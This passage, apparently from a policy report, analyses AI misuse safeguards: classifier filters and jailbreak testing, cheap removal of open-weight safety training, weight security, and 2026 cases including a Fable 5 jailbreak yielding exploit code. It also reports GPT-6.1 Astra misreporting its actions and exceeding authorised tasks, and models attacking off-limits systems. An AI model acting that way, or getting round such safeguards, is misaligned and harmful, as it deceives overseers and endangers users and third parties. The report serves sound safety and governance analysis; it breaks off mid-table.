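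Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, with rules about chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. The filters cut the attack success rate from 86% to less than 5%. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and running the model took 23.7% more computing. This is a large gain in protection for modest increases in refusals and computing. However, people had not spent thousands of hours attacking this version. When the researchers applied the same improvements to the prototype's broader rules, the false-alarm rate on real traffic was about 1.74%, so covering more subjects may block more harmless requests.

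A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a successor whose main filter checks each answer together with the request, which makes a dangerous answer harder to disguise. Running this filter on all traffic would take a lot of compute, so the final system first runs a "probe", which uses very little compute to check the calculations inside the model as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the main filter, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

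The table compares the four designs. A serious breach is a method that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight weapons questions.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaches found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Older design:** separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| **Single filter** that reads request and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
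| **Small filter**, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| **Final design:** probe, then a filter | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in the computation that the filters need. If the older design added 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model, as in the 2025 test, the final one would add less than 1%. A developer could hardly object to a requirement for such filters on the grounds that they use too much computation.

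Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so the fall is smaller than that comparison suggests. The rate also counts every refusal, whether or not the request was harmless.

The evidence on breaches is weaker still. If the final design were no better than the older one, testers would have found about 3.7 serious breaches in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests.

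No tester found a way to get all eight answers from the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours. Testers in the paid programme also failed to get all eight from the design with a small and a larger filter, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. A long test without a complete breach therefore does not show that the best attackers would fail. All the researchers on the 2026 paper also worked at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result.

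Even a successful attacker may end up with a less useful model. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one of the attacks and to 49% under another. Since the two results differ so much, it would be unwise to assume that the next attack will reduce accuracy as much.

### When layers fail together

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from the human test. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safeguards and 14% of the time against one with trained refusals. Adding the input filter reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the output filter reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters. The figures are therefore not comparable with the 86% in the automated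 test.

Multiplying the miss rates of the filters in a layered defence gives the combined miss rate only if the filters fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two filters alone would miss 100 of 1,000 dangerous requests, or 10%. If their failures are independent, the second filter misses 10 of the 100 requests that the first missed, so 1% of the 1,000 get past both.

But suppose the developer trained both filters on the same examples, which left them with similar gaps. The second might then miss 60 of the 100, and 6% of the requests would get through. If the two filters had exactly the same gaps, the second would add nothing. The general rule is:

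share that both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

A developer has to measure the last term, and should do so with testers who try to beat both filters. Attackers keep changing a request until it works, so they look for the gaps the filters share.

Combining different kinds of layers can help. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, combining the probe with an ordinary filter stopped more attacks than combining two ordinary filters, and used less compute. The probe's scores also resembled a filter's less than two filters' scores resembled each other.

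The same caution applies to Sharma and colleagues' illustration of how filters reduce uplift. They assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project. A ten-step project that needed a detailed answer at every step would then succeed only 0.6% of the time. This figure assumes that the steps are independent, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification. An attack that works on one step may well work on the next.

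### Forty thousand false alarms

Dangerous requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter stops are harmless. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer receives 10 million requests a day and ten are dangerous. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would flag about 40,000 harmless requests. If it also caught nine of the ten dangerous ones, only about one in 4,400 flagged requests would be dangerous.

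If staff spent two minutes on each alarm, the developer would need about 170 people working eight-hour days. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would still leave 5,000 false alarms a day. Developers therefore have to let software make most of the decisions, and it makes sense to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A single alarm may justify withholding one answer, since the user can usually rephrase the question. It is very weak evidence for closing an account or calling the police, which should depend on a pattern of requests and a person's judgement.

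### How long a breach takes

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how much work an expert needs to get past a model's safeguards, which a list of blocked attacks doesn't show. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Getting past the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new method. AISI expects a beginner would need far longer.

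This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only two models in one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI found that other recent models still failed against simple, widely available attacks. Protection also varied by subject within a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the effort needed to jailbreak it at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

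AISI attributes most of the variation in how well models resist attacks to how much work developers put into their defences. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance (R² = 0.097). Legislators therefore should not expect safeguards to improve just because models get more capable.

AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. A safeguard that takes seven hours to breach is not much of an obstacle to a determined group with the right skills. Once someone publishes a method, others can use it in minutes until the developer fixes the weakness.

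Safeguards can be worthwhile even if they only delay misuse. AISI points out that the cost of building a model with a given ability falls over time, so dangerous abilities will eventually reach models with poor protection. Strong safeguards on the leading models can give hospitals, software companies and governments time to prepare, though the value of that time depends on whether they use it.

### The cost to biologists and security staff

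A biologist studying how a virus spreads, or a hospital security team looking for flaws in its own network, may ask the same questions as an attacker, so filters can block legitimate work. An average refusal rate can hide this problem.

Suppose virologists send 10,000 of a developer's 10 million daily requests, and the developer refuses 0.05% of all requests, or 5,000. If 2,000 of those refusals go to virologists, the developer turns away a fifth of their requests while most users notice nothing. These numbers are invented, but tests also suggest that false alarms can fall more heavily on scientific requests. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false alarms was more noticeable for chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe, used alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the ordinary filters did.

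OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. If the claim is right, developers can sometimes reduce both unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals. But an average over all harmless requests may be a poor measure of how often the model refuses harmless requests from security professionals.

It is harder to say how much the filters prevent. AISI found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). But the trial by Hong and colleagues did not show that chatbots helped beginners complete the laboratory work. A filter that blocks advice a beginner could not have used does little to protect the public and still slows biologists down.

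The complaint justifies narrower filters and vetted access for professionals, but not removing filters from public models. Most people never need detailed help with making a dangerous virus, and the harm from one successful misuse could be enormous. The case for broad filters on cybersecurity is weaker because many people have a good reason to ask about it. AISI similarly notes that when a subject has few harmless applications, it may be easier to prevent misuse without blocking useful work.

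### What "sufficiently robust" could mean in law

The EU Code of Practice does not say how a developer should measure whether its safeguards are robust enough. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across companies. The lack of an agreed method has already caused difficulties. When people feared that attackers could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, government officials improvised and concerns were passed on through informal channels, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*.

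A law could require the developer to specify whom its safeguards should stop and provide evidence that they do. It cannot sensibly require that nobody ever breaches a safeguard, because every system AISI tested would have failed. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends much the same approach in five steps: the developer states its requirements, lists its safeguards, gathers evidence with help from outsiders, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether all this is enough.

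Four measurements would give such a requirement some content:

- **Effort to breach.** Independent experts with a stated level of skill, tools and access would record how long they took to find a method that worked on most requests in a field. The developer would report biology and cybersecurity separately.
- **What the attacker gets.** Testers would compare the answers they obtained with those of the same model without safeguards.
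- **Time to repair.** The developer would report how long it took to notice a breach and fix it, and outsiders would test the fix.
- **Harmless refusals.** The developer would report these for ordinary users and for affected professions, such as virologists and network defenders.

A regulator would need all four measurements because a developer can improve any one by letting the others get worse. Anthropic's prototype resisted attackers well but would have refused nearly half of ordinary traffic. GovAI recommends several of the same measurements and wants developers to report on each major version of a service, since the same model may have different safeguards for different customers.

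Effort to breach is the best of the four as a minimum standard because it comes closest to measuring who could succeed. For example, a law could require that a skilled tester need at least 40 hours to breach the safeguards against biological misuse. The exact figure would be somewhat arbitrary. Results would also vary with the testers' luck, so a regulator would want several independent attempts. As attack tools improved, the same safeguards would take less time to breach.

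The measurements could then be used to estimate risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches an argument that a model's safeguards keep the added risk of large-scale harm below a set threshold. The argument assumes that the developer can notice rising risk and respond within a month, a period the paper describes as an arbitrary placeholder. A regulator could check this assumption against how long the developer's past repairs took. If they took six weeks, the developer would have to work faster, strengthen its safeguards in advance or restrict access until it had fixed the problem.

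## Tests of safeguards on models anyone can download

The filters, monitoring and account bans that protect a hosted model do not restrict anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model. The developer can publish an improved version but cannot make anyone switch to it or delete the old one.

A downloaded model includes its trained refusals, but anyone who has the model can remove them by training it further. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who undid the safety training of a model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200 of computing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that retraining a model on harmless, commonly used data can also weaken refusals, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may make it less safe without noticing.

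Most people could not do this retraining themselves, but as Tse and colleagues explain, one skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for anyone to download. They think hardware limits the danger somewhat, because the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power to run and retrain. This hinders casual users more than organised groups, which can rent the hardware.

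A developer that wants to publish a model's weights therefore has to do its safety work beforehand. It can try to keep dangerous abilities out of the model, and it can test how dangerous the model would be if someone removed every safeguard.

### Removing dangerous material before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model stays ignorant of a subject if its developer removes that subject from the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the most heavily filtered model, they removed every document containing two or more terms from a list related to dangerous biology. This removed about 8% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9% from a shorter final phase. For a gentler version, they used a small model to check the flagged documents in the final phase and put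 the harmless ones back. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The researchers then asked the models questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. When the models could not compare a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They matched the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated abilities, such as common sense and general knowledge.

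The more important test was whether an attacker could put the knowledge back. The researchers trained the filtered models on text about the missing subject, and the models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times the resistance of models whose safeguards the researchers had added after training, probably because safeguards added later mostly hide what a model knows. A little retraining brings that knowledge back, while a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

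The 300 million tokens are a small amount of text, about one part in 1,800 of the original training data, and the retraining took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing power needed would not stop an attacker, but they think a lack of good training text might. The collection they used has about 24,000 documents, and other researchers spent more than $200,000 on it, related collections and the tests. Text about real weapons would presumably be harder to assemble. This would be a serious obstacle for a beginner, but less of one for a government programme or a group that includes trained biologists.

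Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding a second technique, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous subjects, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the text could read it without the model. This is only partly reassuring, because a model might also explain the text or help the person apply it.

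O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the method works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language. If they are right, it would do little about hacking, because a model that writes good software has already learned much of what hacking requires from ordinary code.

### Later work on filtering

The models were small and weaker than others of their size, and the tests were multiple-choice. Two studies from 2026 tried to improve the method, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

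Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. For example, a developer could remove a passage about a disease outbreak from a news article about a war and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. To predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the computation they had used, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject, and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

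The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, which is encouraging because leading models are far larger than those tested. Resistance to retraining was less impressive. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical ability after token filtering as after a leading method of removing knowledge from a finished model, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Document filtering's advantage was much smaller than O'Brien and colleagues found with a different set-up, so a regulator should not assume that every filter provides a tenfold gain.

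The study also addressed the concern that a model lacking knowledge of a subject would fail to refuse questions about it when it should. After the same refusal training, the model with token filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it did not start refusing ordinary requests.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training that makes a model worse at the unwanted subject. To bring a one-billion-parameter model treated this way up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. This would be a substantial improvement if it holds for larger models and dangerous subjects, but it is too early to rely on it for a frontier release.

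Filtering training data has been the usual safeguard for biological design tools, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. The paper describes this safeguard's resistance to retraining as untested. Researchers had improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by training it on the missing genomes, but without an unfiltered version to compare it with, they could not tell how much protection the filtering had given.

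Another objection is political. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the same technique can suppress any information someone considers unwanted. A government could use it to keep a model from learning about a massacre, and users might never know. This is a good reason for developers to be open about what they filter, but O'Brien and colleagues found that leading developers who mentioned filtering gave no precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. A law could require developers to publish the categories they filter and the share of text removed, without revealing the dangerous material.

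### Measuring the worst case before release

Developers have often tested open-weight models by counting how many dangerous requests they refuse, but this is a weak test because anyone can remove the refusals. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger one (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

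OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a model like OpenAI's from scratch. It trained a version of its model that almost never refused requests and showed that this version could keep its general abilities. It then trained the model further to be as good as possible at dangerous biology, with access to a web browser, and separately at hacking. OpenAI did not release these versions.

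The researchers compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, and about three to five points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model with a browser.

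The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. Neither the model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

This is a much better test than counting refusals, since it measures what someone could do with the weights. It may still understate the danger, because Wallace and colleagues used fairly small sets of specialised data and simple tools, and did not put back the biological text that OpenAI had filtered out. Methods of drawing out a model's abilities will also improve after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights. A developer should therefore leave a wider safety margin for an open-weight model than for one it hosts.

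The study also reports that OpenAI cut several biology-related data sets roughly in half for gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such cut. Halving the material seems to achieve much less than removing nearly all of it.

### Comparing a release with what is already available

Wallace and colleagues also argued that the release would add little risk because, on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. This kind of comparison, called marginal-risk analysis, makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if people can download an equally dangerous one. Theirs was cautious in one respect, because they gave the rival models no special training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

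But small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose experts consider a score of 50 on some test too dangerous for open release, and the best open-weight model scores 35. If each new model scores three points more than the last, every developer can say its release adds little, but the sixth release will score 53. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and say developers should also consider absolute risk. In practice, that means setting a limit in advance and keeping to it even after another developer has come close.

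The most relevant successor from 2026 is the framework by Tse and colleagues, which recommends a procedure rather than reporting a new experiment. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote it with Z.AI, which develops open-weight models. The framework treats worst-case testing with retraining as necessary before an open release. It also recommends that an open-weight model count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because its developer cannot screen out anyone who might misuse it. Z.AI's involvement makes the recommendations more persuasive, since they would restrict its own releases, but following them is voluntary.

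The EU Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) also requires safeguards to withstand retraining, taking into account how the developer distributes the model. A developer that released a dangerous model for download with refusal training as its only safeguard would find it hard to show that it had complied.

### What the lag means for restrictions on closed models

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. For hacking, AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues cited a gap of six to twelve months. These figures come from different measures, so they don't prove that the gap has halved.

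The short lag between closed and open-weight models limits what restrictions on closed models can achieve. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous hacking ability in January, and its developer offers that ability only to vetted users. On AISI's figures, an open-weight model with similar abilities would appear between May and August. After that, anyone who could run the open-weight model could get a similar ability without being vetted.

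The restriction would still have given defenders four to seven months. A large software company might repair the most serious flaws in that time. If a hospital needed a year to replace its old systems, the restriction would cover only a third to just over half of that year. Early access to the restricted model would help defenders use the time.

Restrictions may also keep some value after an open-weight model catches up, because many would-be offenders lack the hardware or skill to run a large model and would try a hosted chatbot first. An average lag can hide differences between subjects. If open-weight developers filtered their data thoroughly, their models might catch up in programming within months and stay years behind in dangerous biology.

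Because of the lag, regulators can use dangerous results from closed models to anticipate what open-weight models may soon be able to do. Similarly, Tse and colleagues suggest that developers study misuse of comparable hosted models to learn how people may be misusing downloaded ones.

### Theft as involuntary release

Someone who steals a closed model's weights has the same access as someone who downloads an open-weight model. In some ways theft is worse than open release. The developer may have relied on filters that aren't part of the weights, and may never have tested the model for public release. The thief may also keep the copy secret, so defenders and researchers gain nothing from it. But theft gives fewer people access than a public release does, unless the thief publishes the weights.

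RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each describes the attackers a developer should be able to stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers making opportunistic attacks;
3. criminal groups and insiders;
4. ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies;
5. the highest-priority operations by those agencies.

The EU Code (Samwald et al.) mentions RAND's report as relevant guidance but does not adopt its levels. Instead, it requires developers to protect against a defined outside attacker, roughly at RAND's third level. This attacker is comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack, starting with substantial cyberattack tools but no access to the company. Developers must also protect against insiders and any other attackers they expect, given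 what their models can do.

The Code therefore doesn't automatically require protection against a foreign intelligence service. That seems too low a standard for the most dangerous models. Training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, so stealing a comparable model for €1 million would be far cheaper than training one, and a government could afford to spend much more. If a developer has a model that can attack well-protected networks but leaves state attackers out of its security goal, the AI Office should expect a good explanation.

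The required measures include a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption, and limits on who can access the weights. The Code also suggests limiting how fast data can leave the system. For example, a one-trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte. At a limit of one megabyte per second, copying it would take more than 11 days, so a security team that noticed within a day would lose less than a tenth of it. The Code's definition of insiders includes AI models that might copy their own weights, so developers must also isolate the models while they run.

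The security commitment exempts any model less capable than one that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing it. With downloadable models four to seven months behind closed ones, many closed models would lose their protection within a year, which saves developers money and lets them concentrate on their newest work.

However, the Code does not explain how to compare models with different strengths. A downloadable model may be better than a closed one at most tasks but weak in virology because its developer filtered its training data. If the closed model's developer relied on an overall comparison, it could stop protecting weights that contained more dangerous biological knowledge. The exemption should apply only when the downloadable model is at least as capable in each dangerous field. This condition will matter more if filtering becomes common.

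### The case for open weights

One argument for open weights is that they allow research that is difficult with hosted access. With the weights, researchers can examine a model's internal calculations, check its developer's claims and repeat one another's experiments. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study the difference. Developers of closed models could give vetted researchers similar access, and Tse and colleagues recommend this for some models that are too risky to publish. But the developer would choose who could study the model and could end their access at any time.

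Open weights also help smaller companies compete by letting them build on a strong model without paying to train one. A hospital can keep patient records on its own computers, and a university can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. Toh and Jain reply that much of this does not require the most capable models. They propose open weights for education, registration for more capable research models, and access to frontier models only for vetted organisations. This would meet the needs of the hospital and the university fairly well, as long as a weaker model is good enough for their work.

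Toh and Jain's plan is a weaker answer to the concern about dependence on a few firms. A government or company that uses a hosted frontier model can lose access if the developer changes its terms or its home country imposes restrictions, whereas a downloaded copy keeps working. Under the plan, frontier access would still depend on someone else's permission, even if a regulator decided who qualified. The plan would also need agreement between countries, since a developer in one country could publish what another country had restricted.

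Defenders benefit too, because they can run open-weight models on their own networks and adapt them to look for flaws. Tse and colleagues say that the overall effect depends on whether defences improve faster than attackers gain new abilities. This probably differs by field, because a company can often distribute a software fix within days, while a vaccine takes much longer to develop and produce. The benefit to defenders is therefore a stronger argument for open weights in cybersecurity than in biology.

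According to Toh and Jain, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks and act on them. The conclusion was reasonable for models that added little to what people could already do. It is less persuasive for an open-weight model that matches the best closed ones, because people may not already have an equally capable model without safeguards. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend the most intensive testing for releases that are more capable than the best closed models, and lighter checks for those well behind them.

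A developer can also delay the decision to publish a model's weights. According to the same framework, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until the weights are published, the developer can still fix the model or decide not to release them. Users have to wait a few more months to run the model independently, which seems a small drawback when the release is permanent.

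## Cases of restricted access and withheld release

OpenAI set the precedent for holding back a language model in February 2019. It feared that people would use GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only a much smaller version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could not take back any of these releases, because anyone could keep a copy of the weights. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) argued for an alternative in which the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through an interface it controls. In the main cases from 2026, developers combine the two approaches by keeping the weights and giving access to a few users at first, then to more over time.

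### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting.

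Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

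Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, an average of about 200 each. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations. The count is Anthropic's own and covers flaws found. Partners may take much longer to fix them.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a successor under two names. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 was the same underlying model with much stricter filters, and anyone could use it. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

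Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company set the filters. They block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws, which a defender might also make. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filters should unlock something in this margin rather than the dangerous abilities. Anthropic made the margin larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that it would frustrate users.

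The restrictions make little difference to most work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which covers the latest version of the two models, gives scores of 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2 on a test of scientific research. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks on which the safeguards were triggered. The loss is probably larger for virologists and security testers.

The arrangement lets the public use most of the model's capabilities, which a complete restriction would not. But it also gives anyone who can get past the filters access to the dangerous model, whereas outsiders had no version of Mythos Preview to jailbreak.

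### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had reported a way of prompting Fable 5 that made it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*, this included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

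Anthropic argued that the breach was minor. It tested older and weaker models on the same material and reported that many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all of them could produce the same exploit. If so, the Amazon method gave an attacker nothing new, though a better version of it might have been more harmful. These are Anthropic's own findings, and the company had a strong interest in getting its product back on the market, but other laboratories could check them fairly easily because Anthropic named the models.

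Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

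Export controls were poorly suited to this problem. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a German hospital lost it. The order also covered Mythos 5, so organisations that the programme had selected to defend critical software lost their most capable tool for at least two weeks. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for other partners in the United States and abroad.

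The episode does show the value of agreeing beforehand on how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone acts. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily someone else could find it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score low on the first two criteria. Officials with such a scale might have asked for a better filter and left the models running. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that have their own models or products to protect, so a government using it would need to be able to do its own scoring.

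### Daybreak and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI started from a public model and loosened its safeguards for vetted customers. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (10 August 2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removed the outer filters from GPT-5.6 Sol for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking repairs. Daybreak Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and do better at certain specialised hacking tasks.

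OpenAI measured how often each version would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining administrator privileges. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 1.5% of the time with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. Blue made almost no difference because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out such requests 95.0% of the time.

In one published example, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with a request for a tool to bypass a Mac's password store and decrypt the browser's cookies. The request did not establish that the user had permission to do this to that machine. Protection under Red access therefore depends mostly on choosing the right customers and noticing if one misbehaves.

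OpenAI was meanwhile preparing a more capable model, Astra. On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached it, and released the model on 3 September.

A Critical rating therefore delayed the public release but did not prevent it. OpenAI held up parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, then judged that they reduced the risk enough. In the public version, a separate monitor reads the model's reasoning and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then review the action and continue, but a task run through the API ends. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

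At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work, and OpenAI said that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. But at the end of November, according to OpenAI, Blue customers still had the standard safeguards on Astra unless their organisation also had Red approval. OpenAI was tightening its levels as its models improved. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber required separate approval as well. In August OpenAI had offered both levels to individuals and organisations, but by November individuals could no longer apply for Red.

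OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided whether the safeguards were good enough. Its evidence that Astra would stay within its instructions included a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack off-limits systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. In AISI's supply-chain test, however, Astra attacked outsiders far more often than Sol. The tests used different scenarios, so both results may be correct, but a decision based only on OpenAI's test would have missed the problem AISI found.

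### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI said on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The details come mainly from an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the Wall Street Journal. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model misreported its actions more often than its predecessor and went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them.

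Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* also reports that the new model wrote better, handled complex jobs on its own and gave up less easily. These gains may be related to the faults. A model trained to keep going when a task gets hard has more chances to use an unapproved tool, and Jain described a trade-off between the two.

Staged access would not have solved this problem. Vetting users helps when the danger is a malicious customer, as with Mythos Preview, but a model that misreports its own work will mislead honest users such as hospitals too. If the developer cannot correct or contain that behaviour, it has good reason to withhold the model from everyone.

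A developer that shelves a release may still use the model internally. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would keep the base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the faults and train for the right behaviour. By the end of November, OpenAI listed GPT-6.2 Astra among the models its customers could use. The decision therefore left a gap of at most about two months in the Astra line, so it was closer to delaying the technology than abandoning it.

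### What each level of access requires

The table sorts these arrangements into four levels. The details come from the companies' rules in late 2026, including Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which since 6 October has had three tiers called Defense, Red Team and Specialized.

| Level | Examples | Identity checks | Permitted uses | Logging and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
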